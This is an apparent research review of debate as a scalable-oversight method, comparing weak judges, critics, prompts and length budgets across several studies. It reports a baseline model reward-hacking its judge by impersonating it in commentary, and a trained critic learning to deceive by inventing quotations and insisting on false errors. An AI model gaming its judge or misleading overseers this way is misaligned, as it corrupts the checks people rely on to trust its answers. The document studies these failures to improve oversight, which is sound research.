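These figures measure Alice's own answers, not the judge's verdicts. Debate gained about two points, or 45% of the gap between the baseline's best score and the answer-key run. The team calls this share the "performance gap recovered". Weak-to-strong training studies measure the gap from the weak supervisor's score instead, so percentages from the two kinds of study are not comparable. The judge scored 66.7% when it solved the problems itself.

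After the baseline peaked, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy peaked later and stayed there. This difference matters more in practice than the peak itself, because on a task without an answer key, a developer could not see the baseline's peak and would not know when to stop training.

To follow the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

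$$\text{MCC} = \frac{A_c R_i - A_i R_c}{\sqrt{(A_c + A_i)(R_c + R_i)(A_c + R_c)(A_i + R_i)}}$$

Here $A_c$ and $A_i$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions the judge accepts, and $R_c$ and $R_i$ are the numbers it rejects. Suppose Alice solves 75 problems out of 100, and the judge accepts all 75 correct solutions along with 15 of the 25 incorrect ones. The judge is 85% accurate, but its coefficient is only 0.58 because it accepts most of the incorrect solutions. The coefficient also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions. It declined steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

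The baseline Alice learned crude tricks, such as inserting commentary that impersonated the judge. About 90% of her solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The debate-trained Alice didn't develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

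### What the comparison matched

Debate and the baseline had the same starting model, fixed judge, problems and number of judge votes, but their training differed. Debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Debate also needed more training steps to reach its peak.

Debate's slower learning complicates the claim that it prevents hacking. At any given step, the baseline has had more chance to learn the judge's weaknesses, so some of the delay before hacking could come from debate's lower learning rate. Running the baseline at the same rate, with half as many solutions per step, would measure this. The problem affects the comparison of peaks less, because that comparison uses each run's best point. There is also some evidence that debate had settled. When the team played saved versions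 of Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later ones, neither clearly improved after about 40% of training.

The two-point gain is probably real. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but the team warns that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits or prompts, and the baseline pools three random seeds.

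In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say, in a post about the paper with the same title, that Alice's accuracy would then collapse during training. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this and gave similar results. So the baseline beats debate without a limit, and debate wins only after the experimenters adjust the rules. A developer without an answer key could still notice Bob winning nearly every debate, but might miss a subtler failure.

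Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters to insist that Alice had made a catastrophic error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would accept a Bob who lies, because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare him to a lawyer who must make the best case whatever the facts. They are less happy with his emphatic style, since a limit that prevents it may also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake.

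### Instructions to mislead

The DeepMind team also tried prompting the players to mislead the judge, instructing Alice to give a wrong final answer. At first she complied clumsily, making unexplained leaps in her reasoning and sometimes revealing that she was supposed to be wrong. With training she learned to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as in the ordinary runs, both with and without Bob.

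Bob, by contrast, became less honest. His usual prompt described him as an "honest broker" who should confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely did, and he behaved the same way as a Bob prompted to make the strongest case against Alice. In both experiments, the reward determined the behaviour regardless of the prompt.

This matters for the honesty-training confound because a model that lies badly before training may lie better once training rewards lying. With a weakened judge, Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution and claim that she had misread the question. Studies that only sample from honesty-trained models miss this change, so debate with such models may look safer than it would after training. But following an instruction to mislead is a mild form of dishonesty, as Kenton and colleagues say, and a model that had learned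 to deceive for its own reasons might not stop so easily.

### Whether the critic needs training

If debate helps because two players compete, a critic trained to win should help more than one who merely follows a prompt. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without training anything. For each problem, the team sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a weaker open model estimated the probability that each solution was correct after reading each critique. They could then calculate what would happen if either player chose its best draft from a smaller sample. In a pool of $N$ drafts, the one ranked $r$ from the bottom comes out on top of $n$ random draws with probability

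$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The best of 50 drafts has a 2% chance of being selected when $n = 1$ and about an 18% chance when $n = 10$. Raising $n$ for only one player shows how much that player's effort contributes.

On programming problems, selecting the solutions that most impressed the judge lowered accuracy, which is reward hacking without any training. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the critic's best critiques made almost no further difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs, so most of the benefit came from having a critic at all.

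Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse, so they consider it essential to train Bob alongside Alice. They give few details of those runs. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 problems in its main experiment, and its estimates become noisier as the critic selects more strongly, so it could have missed a small benefit.

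Both results could be correct. A fixed critic may be enough while the solver is choosing among its ordinary drafts, but not after long training has taught the solver to get past it. Arcadia Alignment raises a similar possibility, that training the critic helps only after the solver starts to exploit an untrained one. Testing this would take two full training runs with the same learning rate and word limit, one with Bob fixed at his starting ability and one with Bob still learning.

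## Stronger judges and different judge prompts

Debate experiments pair a strong debater with a weaker judge, and improving either model can raise the score. Experimenters therefore need to know how far apart the two models are on the chosen task. The models' sizes or version numbers may not be a reliable guide to this.

### Four ways to measure the gap

A model's name can be a misleading guide to how well it does a task. For their debate-training study, Kenton and colleagues chose a judge that was smaller and less capable than the model they planned to train. But when the judge solved the mathematics problems itself, it did slightly better than the model did until the model had received some training.

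The gap was measured by solo solve rate, which suits tasks such as mathematics and code, where a model can attempt the whole problem. But a judge has to check an answer, and a model that is good at solving problems may be poor at checking answers.

Other experimenters use benchmark rank to compare model strength. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater because it ranks above the judge models on public leaderboards. The team considers it an advantage that leaderboards cover many abilities at once, but a model's rank is a weak guide to how it will do on particular questions. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges, was right on 93% of the questions before it read any debate. The team didn't report how many the debater could answer, so the gap between debater and judge on those questions is unknown. The team argues that a debater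 assigned a false statement needs to be persuasive more than it needs to know the answer.

Hiding a text from the judge creates a gap purely in information, even between two copies of the same model. Experimenters can measure this gap by comparing the judge's accuracy with and without the text. In Khan and colleagues' QuALITY debates, the difference for the language model judge was more than 44 points.

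Classification accuracy is the measure closest to the judge's real job. The experimenter shows the judge the strong model's answers, without arguments, and asks which are correct. The experimenter then gives a copy of the strong model the same task and compares the two scores. This requires an answer key.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues collected enough data to compare solve rates with classification. Their proposer-critic protocol works as follows.

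1. A strong model, the proposer, answers a problem.
2. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the answer and decides whether to agree or disagree with it.
3. Both write two rounds of speeches, and neither sees the other's speech from the same round.
4. A weaker judge reads the problem, the answer and the speeches, and labels the answer correct or incorrect.

The instructions describe this as a collaborative review in which both participants can win. A critic who objects to an answer that the judge accepts loses, so it has a reason to agree with good answers. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer with no critic.

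The team held the initial answers fixed across conditions, so debate could not look better just because the proposer wrote a better answer. The exception was the pairing of two Gemini models, where consultancy used the same problems as debate but not always the same answers.

The judge could see everything the debaters saw. The code tasks were 976 programming-competition problems from CodeContests+, which uses hidden tests to check whether a solution is correct. The logic tasks were the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid.

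Most of the proposers' answers were correct, so a judge who accepted everything would have had respectable accuracy. The team therefore used macro-F1. If the judge accepts $A_c$ correct and $A_i$ incorrect answers, and rejects $R_c$ correct and $R_i$ incorrect ones, then

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2A_c}{2A_c + A_i + R_c} + \frac{2R_i}{2R_i + A_i + R_c}\right)$$

If 74 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 74%. Its macro-F1 is only 0.43, because its F1 score on the incorrect answers is zero.

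The table gives debate's lead in points (hundredths of macro-F1) with 95% confidence intervals. Qwen is a family of open models from Alibaba, gpt-oss is a pair of open models from OpenAI, and 35B means 35 billion parameters.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's lead over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
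| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate gained 14 to 16 points in three pairings and nothing measurable in the other two. Elasky and colleagues calculate that their tests in those two pairings could reliably detect only leads of about three to five points or more, so debate may have had a smaller benefit there.

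The gap in solve rates doesn't predict where debate helps. Debate helped a great deal with the pairing of Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, even though their gap of 8.5 points was the smallest. It had no effect with Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, which are 13 points apart.

With the two larger Qwen models, debate's 14-point lead over consultancy in macro-F1 corresponds to a smaller gain in the judge's accuracy, from about 80% to 88%. Most of the gain came from catching more wrong answers. The paper's error counts imply that this judge accepted about 61% of wrong answers after a consultancy and 33% after a debate. It rarely rejected correct answers, and did so at about the same rate under both protocols.

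### When the critic knows something the judge doesn't

Models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, but a critic with this advantage does not always help the judge. Elasky and colleagues found this "generator-verifier gap" in all five debaters, including the two that gave the judge no benefit. A critic can easily show the gap, because when it checks answers from a copy of itself, its accuracy exceeds the copy's solve rate whenever it rejects more wrong answers than correct ones. The gpt-oss critic rejected wrong answers on 15% of the problems and correct answers on 3%, a gap of 12 points, but the judge gained nothing from it.

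They propose instead that debate helps when the critic classifies answers better than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The next table compares the classification scores, calculated from the error counts and gains the paper reports.

| Debater and judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, reading only the answer | Gap in points | Debate's lead |
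|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | +19 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | +18 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | +12 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | −6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | +1 | −0.2 |

The gap separates the pairings that gained from those that didn't, but it doesn't rank the gains. The two Claude models have the smallest positive gap of the successful pairings and the largest lead. The gpt-oss-20B judge shows why solve rates mislead. It solved fewer code problems than Qwen3.5-35B but was much better at spotting its debater's mistakes, so its critic didn't help it.

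In the successful pairings, the judge's score after a debate was within about three points of the critic's. In the pairing of the two larger Qwen models, a supervisor who accepted the critic's vote without using the judge would have scored about 0.86, slightly more than the judge's 0.833. The judge therefore added little to the critic on these tasks. A judge is supposed to protect the supervisor from a misleading critic, but this experiment can't show whether it would, because the critic had no incentive to mislead.

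Elasky and colleagues tested whether judges checked the critic's claims by having Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. They looked at cases where the verdict was right. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges had checked the answer in 91% to 100% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the Qwen3-4B judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. Having a critic present seems to have made these two judges less likely to check. No person has verified a sample of the ratings, but a drop from 82% to 31% is too large for ordinary rating errors to explain.

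One debate between copies of Qwen3.5-122B shows the process working. The problem asked for a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The proposer's program rejected a request as too small only if $s$ was less than $n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n - 1$. When the judge read only the answer, it retraced the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge rederived it, tried $n = 3$, $s = 3$, and rejected the program because the minimum sum for three nodes is 5, so no such tree exists.

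In a gpt-oss debate, the critic also found a real error. The proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1 when $n = 0$. The critic named this case but misreported what the program printed. The judge responded with a table of checks that included a special rule for $n = 0$ that wasn't in the code, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. Both conditions also failed together in both unsuccessful pairings, so no pairing tests what happens when the critic is better but the judge doesn't check, or the reverse. The three successful pairings were also the most capable ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's summary of the paper, leads with the idea that the judge must be above some threshold of ability. That may be true of Qwen3-4B, but it is a poor explanation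 for gpt-oss-20B, which, working alone, classified answers better than any other judge in the five pairings.

### A bigger judge for the same debates

The five pairings differ in many ways, so a test that changes only the judge is more informative. Elasky and colleagues ran one by replacing Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge of code debates and consultancies that Qwen3.5-122B had written. They kept the answers and speeches the same.

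| Macro-F1 | 35B judge | 122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The bigger judge raised the consultancy score by 11 points and left the debate score almost unchanged. Debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, which was still statistically significant (p = 0.008).

Suppose a laboratory starts with consultancies and the 35B judge, then adopts debate and the 122B judge in the same month. Its score rises from 0.692 to 0.837, a gain of 14.5 points. How much of this is due to debate depends on which change we count first:

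$$0.145 = \underbrace{0.141}_{\text{debate}} + \underbrace{0.004}_{\text{better judge}} = \underbrace{0.113}_{\text{better judge}} + \underbrace{0.032}_{\text{debate}}$$

If debate comes first, it accounts for 97% of the gain. If the judge comes first, debate accounts for 22%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two changes overlap, and the size of the overlap is

$$(0.837 - 0.805) - (0.833 - 0.692) = -0.109$$

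If the two changes were independent, this number would be zero and their order wouldn't matter. Because it is −0.109, most of what one change contributes would have come from the other anyway. Averaging over the two orders would credit debate with 8.7 points and the judge with 5.8, but that split is only a convention and doesn't correspond to any decision a laboratory faces.

The gain from debate depends on which judge the laboratory would use without it. If it could run the 122B judge anyway, debate adds about three points. If it has some reason to stay with the 35B judge, debate adds 14. Readers can work out these gains only if a paper reports all four scores, rather than just the starting and finishing ones.

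Debate's lead sometimes grows when the judge gets stronger. In Ansh Radhakrishnan's Claude 2 experiment, where the judge could not see the story, training improved the judge that read debates but not the one that read no transcript, so debate's lead grew from about 6 points to 11. A judge that can't see the story needs someone to supply evidence before it can use better reasoning, while a judge that can see everything, as in the code problems, can use better reasoning on its own.

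### A shorter prompt for the judge

The judge's prompt can have almost as large an effect as the judge's size. Elasky and colleagues' original prompt contained four passages meant to make the judge careful.

- The judge had to trace the program through an example itself.
- It had to treat the proposer's defence as biased.
- It could call a program incorrect only if it found a specific input on which the program failed.
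- It should lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

The team began to suspect these passages while reading debates in which the proposer and critic had both rightly called a program correct and the judge had overruled them. The judge had often invented a bug. In one case it claimed that the code corrupted the last item of a list, although the line just above prevented that. So they removed all four passages and had the judges decide the same cases again.

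| Judge and prompt | Open consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (p = 0.12) |

With the 35B judge, deleting some instructions from the prompt raised the consultancy score by eight points and halved debate's lead. The debate scores barely changed across the four rows. With the larger judge and the simpler prompt, debate's lead was no longer statistically significant.

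Elasky and colleagues think the sceptical passages led the smaller judge to overrule correct answers, but their error counts suggest this is at most part of the explanation. With the original prompt, the 35B judge rejected correct answers in 3.5% of consultancies and accepted wrong ones in 16%. Removing every wrongful rejection would have raised its score only to about 0.73, not to the 0.774 it reached with the simpler prompt, so the simpler prompt must also have made the judge catch more wrong answers.

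The rule about failing inputs may be the reason. A judge reading a consultancy had to find a failing input by itself, while a judge reading a debate could often take one from the critic. If so, the original prompt unintentionally gave debate an advantage.

The simpler prompt isn't better for every judge. With the gpt-oss models, it lowered the score under every protocol, from 0.787 to 0.732 for debate and from 0.777 to 0.753 for consultancy. Some of the drop came from formatting problems. The team's software could read only 87% of debate verdicts, down from over 99%, so the deleted passages had apparently helped this judge format its replies. Debate still made no significant difference.

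Elasky and colleagues sensibly treat 7.3 points as the reliable estimate for the two larger Qwen models, but they didn't repeat the test on the ARC-AGI-2 pairings. If a better prompt halved the lead there too, seven or eight points would remain. With only 120 puzzles, the confidence intervals extend about eight to ten points in each direction, so neither result would be clearly different from zero. The two ARC-AGI-2 gains are therefore less secure than their p-values suggest.

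Experimenters could guard against this by tuning the judge's prompt separately for the baseline and for debate, with equal effort, and comparing the best version of each. They should choose the prompts using different problems from the ones they report results on. Elasky and colleagues found the faults in their prompt by reading transcripts from the same problems on which they then tested the replacement.

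### Is a shrinking gain a point against debate?

Elasky and colleagues see debate's smaller lead under the upgraded judge as the expected result. If debate works by giving the judge a signal it lacks, a judge that already has more of that signal should gain less. Supervisors of future systems will fall further behind the models they supervise, so the 35B judge better represents their situation.

The 122B judge is the same model as the proposer, and a developer who doesn't trust the proposer can't solve the problem by using a copy of it as the judge. The fair comparison is therefore between the 35B judge with a debate, which scored 0.833, and the 122B judge with a consultancy, which scored 0.805. The intervals overlap, but the small judge with a critic did at least as well as the large one without.

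Training experiments support the same conclusion. When Kenton and colleagues (2026) used an even weaker judge, the model trained without a critic learned to exploit it very quickly. The model trained with debate held up better but needed an additional round.

The reply doesn't work for the prompt test. Deleting instructions doesn't make the 35B model stronger, so it could have scored 0.774 all along. The critic's advantage over the judge fell from 19 points to 11 with the new prompt, so almost half of the original lead came from a prompt that held the judge back. Even if someone describes this as a judge that needed less help, the gap depends on the instructions as well as the model, and an experimenter can widen it by writing worse instructions.

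The theory also predicts that a judge should gain almost nothing from a critic that is a copy of itself. The 122B model scored 0.86 as a critic and 0.80 as a judge on the same answers. Elasky and colleagues attribute some of this difference to the judge's more sceptical prompt. But the judge scored 0.79 with the simpler prompt, so the difference must have another source, perhaps the instructions in the critic's prompt.

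A larger gap between judge and debater doesn't always help, as Gemma 7B's losses on tasks with nothing hidden showed in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate works best at an intermediate gap. Claude Sonnet 4 may have done worse after debates because it was too close to the debater, and the small open models because they were too far below it. Human judges, whose gap was presumably the largest, gained the most. The team calls this reading tentative because they didn't vary the gap deliberately. It may be right, but it would fit almost any set of results, since it allows debate to fail both when the gap is too small and when it is too large.

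A correct prediction made in advance would count in its favour. Elasky and colleagues suggest an audit that could also serve as this test. Before using debate on a new kind of task, a developer would label a small sample of answers, check whether the critic classifies them better than the judge does alone, and read some debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Nobody has yet reported using this audit to predict how well debate will work and then running the debates to test the prediction.

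The audit sample could not be very small. The standard error of debate's lead in the two unsuccessful pairings was 1.2 to 1.7 points on over 900 code problems, and it would be about four to five points on 100. If the critic's advantage is about as noisy, an audit of 100 problems could distinguish a 15-point advantage from none, but not a five-point one. The audit would also need correct labels for the sample, which are hardest to get on the tasks where a developer would most want to use debate.

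## Transcript length, rounds and extra samples

Debate usually uses more tokens than its baselines. Two models write instead of one, the judge often has more to read, and experimenters may discard most of what the debaters write. Some of debate's lead could therefore come from the extra text, which experimenters could also allow in a simpler protocol.

### Three budgets

Papers tend to give one figure for length or cost, but an oversight experiment uses text in three places.

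- The reading budget is the text that reaches the judge.
- The generation budget is everything the strong models write, including private reasoning and discarded drafts.
- The judge's reasoning budget is what the judge writes before a verdict, multiplied by the number of verdicts.

The number of words the judge reads can differ greatly from the number the models write. Khan and colleagues kept the best of sixteen drafts of each argument, but they generated three candidates for each of the sixteen because some would miss the permitted length. A three-round debate contains six arguments, so it took about 288 drafts. At the target length of 100 words, the debaters wrote nearly 29,000 words, of which the judge read 600. A consultancy contains three arguments with a target of 200 words, so it took about 144 drafts and the same number of words. The two protocols therefore match in what the judge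 reads and roughly in how much argument the models draft. They don't match in private reasoning, because every draft came with a scratchpad that the word limit didn't cover, and a debate has twice as many drafts.

A larger reading budget can help the judge by providing more evidence. A larger generation budget can improve a transcript without lengthening it, because experimenters can choose from more drafts and the model can find errors through private reasoning. More reasoning lets the judge check claims itself, and repeated verdicts average out its random errors. Any of these can also do harm, for example when a consultant defending the wrong answer has more drafts to choose from.

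### Judges that prefer longer arguments

When debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiments revised their arguments in response to criticism, they won more often, but their arguments also became much longer. The team couldn't tell whether the judge was rewarding the revisions or the length, so they ran a tournament between copies of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo told to write 100, 200 or 300 words. Across 291 QuALITY questions, ratings rose with length.

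The team reports that model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, and treats this as a bias. Bias probably explains part of it, but a longer argument about a hidden text can also include more quotes, and a judge has good reason to want more evidence. The tournament measured who won but not whether the judge was right, so it can't separate the two explanations.

The effect of length, like other gains in persuasiveness, largely cancels out in a debate if both sides write the same amount. In a consultancy no opponent offsets it, and the judge's extra trust probably goes mainly to incorrect consultants.

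Models don't always write to the length requested. Claude's arguments sometimes ran 70 words over. When too few drafts fell within the permitted range, Khan and colleagues cut longer ones to fit. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues set a limit of 150 words per turn in the prompt.

### Equal totals or equal sides

A word limit can't make debate and consultancy equal in every respect, because debate has two advocates and consultancy has one. The table shows the maximum amount of expert text that three rounds allow under each team's limits, excluding the judge's questions.

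| Protocol | Words per turn | Judge reads | Words in favour of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate | 150 | 900 | 450 |
| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | 300 | 900 | 900 or none |
| Kenton and colleagues, debate | 150 | 900 | 450 |
| Kenton and colleagues, consultancy | 150 | 450 | 450 or none |

Khan and colleagues gave debate and consultancy the same total length of expert text, so a consultant had twice the space of a debater. Kenton and colleagues gave each advocate the same space, so their debate judges could read twice as much expert text as their consultancy judges. The extra reading might explain some of debate's lead over consultancy in that study, but probably not much, because the team found no significant effect when they cut both protocols from three rounds to one, which removes about two-thirds of the text.

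Khan and colleagues tested length with human judges in two pilot experiments before their main study. The earlier pilot used 32 questions and compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. The later one used 16 questions and, for the first time, gave consultants twice as many words as each debater. They said they did this to rule out the possibility that debate wins because its transcripts are longer. Debate beat consultancy in both pilots.

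This is decent evidence that length doesn't explain the human results, though 16 questions is a small set and the team changed its prompts and sampling between pilots. However, of the 16 judges who filled in a feedback form, 56% found longer debate arguments easier to judge, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful.

### Rounds or characters

Michael and colleagues controlled length differently, doubling the consultant's limits per round and deducting 0.05 points from the judge's score for each extra round. Length is then partly a result of the experiment, because a judge who feels sure will stop early.

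They report that human debates were 68% as long as consultancies and contained 61% as much quoted evidence, but these figures use different units. The table multiplies the average number of rounds by the average expert text per round.

| Who argued | Rounds | Characters per round | Rounds × characters | New quotation per round | Rounds × quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 2.7 | 1,319 | 3,561 | 362 | 977 |
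| People, consultancy | 4.0 | 1,004 | 4,016 | 402 | 1,608 |
| GPT-4, debate | 3.8 | 1,188 | 4,514 | 127 | 483 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 4.2 | 926 | 3,889 | 169 | 710 |

The 68% figure matches the ratio of rounds, 2.7 for debate to 4.0 for consultancy. But debaters used more of their allowance in each round than consultants did, so a human debate was about 89% as long as a human consultancy in characters. The 61% figure for evidence does match the ratio of characters, 977 to 1,608.

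The totals are estimates because they are products of averages. They would equal the true average lengths if long sessions had as much text per round as short ones. If people wrote less per round as a session went on, the products would overstate the length of both protocols, and probably consultancy's more because its sessions varied more in length. A relationship between session length and text per round could move the 89% up or down by a few points, but only a very strong one would bring it to 68%.

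GPT-4's debates had 10% fewer rounds than its consultancies but about 16% more text, so which format was longer depends on whether length is measured in rounds or text.

The right unit of length depends on the question. Rounds measure how often the judge has to wait for a reply, and characters measure how much the judge has to read. Where the judge cannot see the story, quoted characters measure how much of the missing evidence the judge has received. Human debates were shorter than human consultancies on all three measures, so extra text can't explain why judges did better with debates. However, the reduction in reading was closer to a tenth than a third.

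The penalty per round was the same in debate and consultancy, even though a debate round contained about 31% more text, which slightly favoured debate judges. This had little effect on the scores. Human debate judges scored 0.35 points more than consultancy judges on average, and the difference in rounds accounts for only 0.065 of that.

The penalty for continuing may also have made judges stop too soon. Judges decided after a single round, before either debater could answer the other, in 25% of the debates they got wrong, compared with 8% of the consultancies they got wrong. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round or rewarding correct answers more. Either change would probably help debate more than consultancy, so the published ten-point gap probably understates debate's advantage.

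### Cutting each budget in turn

The most direct way to find out what a budget contributes is to run an ablation, which means cutting the budget and seeing what happens. Kenton and colleagues (2024) did this for each of the three budgets.

| Budget | Change | Effect on judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Three rounds cut to one | No significant effect |
| Generation | Best of four drafts cut to a single draft | No substantial fall |
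| Judge's reasoning | Judge reasons step by step instead of answering at once | Lower, or no significant change |

The reasoning result surprised the team, who suspect that a weak judge pays less attention to the debaters' better reasoning when it works through the problem itself. If so, the judge's reasoning and the text it reads partly substitute for each other, and increasing one can make the other less useful.

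Cutting the number of drafts had little effect on accuracy, even though choosing the best of four raised the debaters' Elo ratings. This may be because of how the best draft was chosen. Kenton and colleagues had the debater's own model compare the four drafts, whereas Khan and colleagues scored each draft with a copy of the model that would later judge the debate.

The ablations can't exclude small effects. The study used 128 questions per task, or 384 across the three tasks with a hidden text and 640 across the five text tasks with nothing hidden. If accuracy is about 75% and we treat the conditions as independent samples, two standard errors of a difference are about six points for the hidden-text tasks, five for the text tasks with nothing hidden, and eleven for the single image task. Running the same questions in both conditions would reduce these figures somewhat. But debate's lead over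 the judge alone, on tasks with nothing hidden, was only a few points at best, so the ablations could have missed a contribution of that size from extra rounds.

Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, was about as accurate after six rounds of debate as after one, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. In consultancy, judges' accuracy improved with more rounds, apparently because they became less inclined to believe an incorrect consultant.

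So the number of rounds can change debate's lead over consultancy even when both protocols have the same number. Stopping after one round captures nearly all the benefit of debate but not of consultancy, while running six rounds helps consultancy and, with a weak judge, hurts debate. The team chose three as a compromise because it was the fewest that allowed a criticism in the second round and a defence in the third.

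The same team also had GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript three times, with some randomness in its output, and took the majority verdict. Accuracy on debates rose from about 79% to 83%, while accuracy on consultancies fell by up to half a point.

The arithmetic of voting explains why it helps one protocol and not the other. If a judge is right with probability $p$ each time it considers a question, and its verdicts are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

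$$M(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

A majority of three independent votes is more accurate than a single vote when the probability $p$ that a single vote is correct is above one half, and less accurate when it is below. A judge that was right 79% of the time on every question would reach 89% with three votes. The actual gain was less than half as large, which suggests that the judge got some questions wrong almost every time, and repetition doesn't help with those.

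In a consultancy, the judge is usually right when the consultant defends the correct answer and usually wrong when it doesn't. Suppose, using invented figures, that the judge is right 90% of the time in the first case and 18% in the second, for an average of 54%. Taking the majority of three votes changes these to 97% and 9%, which average 53%. Voting makes the judge more consistent, so it is fooled more often when the consultant defends the wrong answer.

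Pooling the verdicts of several people had a larger effect. With up to six verdicts per question, weighted by confidence, accuracy on debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Consultancy accuracy also rose, but debate stayed ahead. Comparing pooled debate verdicts with single consultancy verdicts would overstate debate's advantage, because part of the difference would come from asking more people.

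### One message from the critic

Elasky and colleagues tested how much of a debate their judges needed. In the "opening-only" version, the judge sees only the answer and the critic's first message. In the matching baseline, the judge sees only the answer.

The table gives results for the code problems with Qwen3.5-122B as the debater and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, using the original judge prompt. The second column shows how many pieces of text the strong model writes per problem, based on the protocol description.

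| What the judge reads | Texts from the strong model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 1 | 0.661 |
| Answer and the critic's first message | 2 | 0.846 |
| Answer and two speeches defending it (open consultancy) | 3 | 0.692 |
| Full debate | 6 | 0.833 |

Adding the critic's first message raised the score by 18.5 points over the answer alone. The score was slightly lower when the four speeches that followed were included. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the first message added 17.7 points with the Gemini models and 14.0 with the Claude models. In the two pairings where debate had failed, the first message made no significant difference.

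In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether it read only the first message or the whole debate. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend labelling answers with a shorter protocol of an answer, one independent critique and a verdict.

The table is also good evidence that debate's lead doesn't come only from more text. A judge who reads one critical message does 15 points better than a judge who reads two speeches of self-defence, even though the strong model writes fewer texts. The content of the text matters more than the amount. But counting texts treats them all alike, and a critic may reason privately at great length before writing a short message. A laboratory comparing costs would need the number of tokens, including the private ones.

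The critic's first message was also enough to make the gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B judges do less checking of their own. The share of correct verdicts that involved some checking fell from 67% when the judge read only the answer to 16% with the message for gpt-oss-20B, and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B. At least for these two judges, then, a critic's message doesn't simply add to what the judge already does.

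Later rounds also added little in the self-play training study and in Kenton and colleagues' ablation. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate, because debate theory gives an important role to answering the opponent. But the debaters in their experiment and in Elasky and colleagues' had not been trained to debate, and training might teach them to use replies better.

### Does a second consultant match the computation?

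Elasky and colleagues also asked whether debate helps only because it uses more computation. A full debate takes six texts from the strong model, while an open consultancy takes three. In what they call a preliminary experiment, they matched the debate's six texts by having two consultants each write and defend their own answer.

| Debater and judge, code problems | One consultant | Two consultants | Difference in points |
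|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.695 | 0.717 | +2.1 (−1.5 to 5.6), p = 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.638 | −5.6 (−9.2 to −2.2), p = 0.003 |

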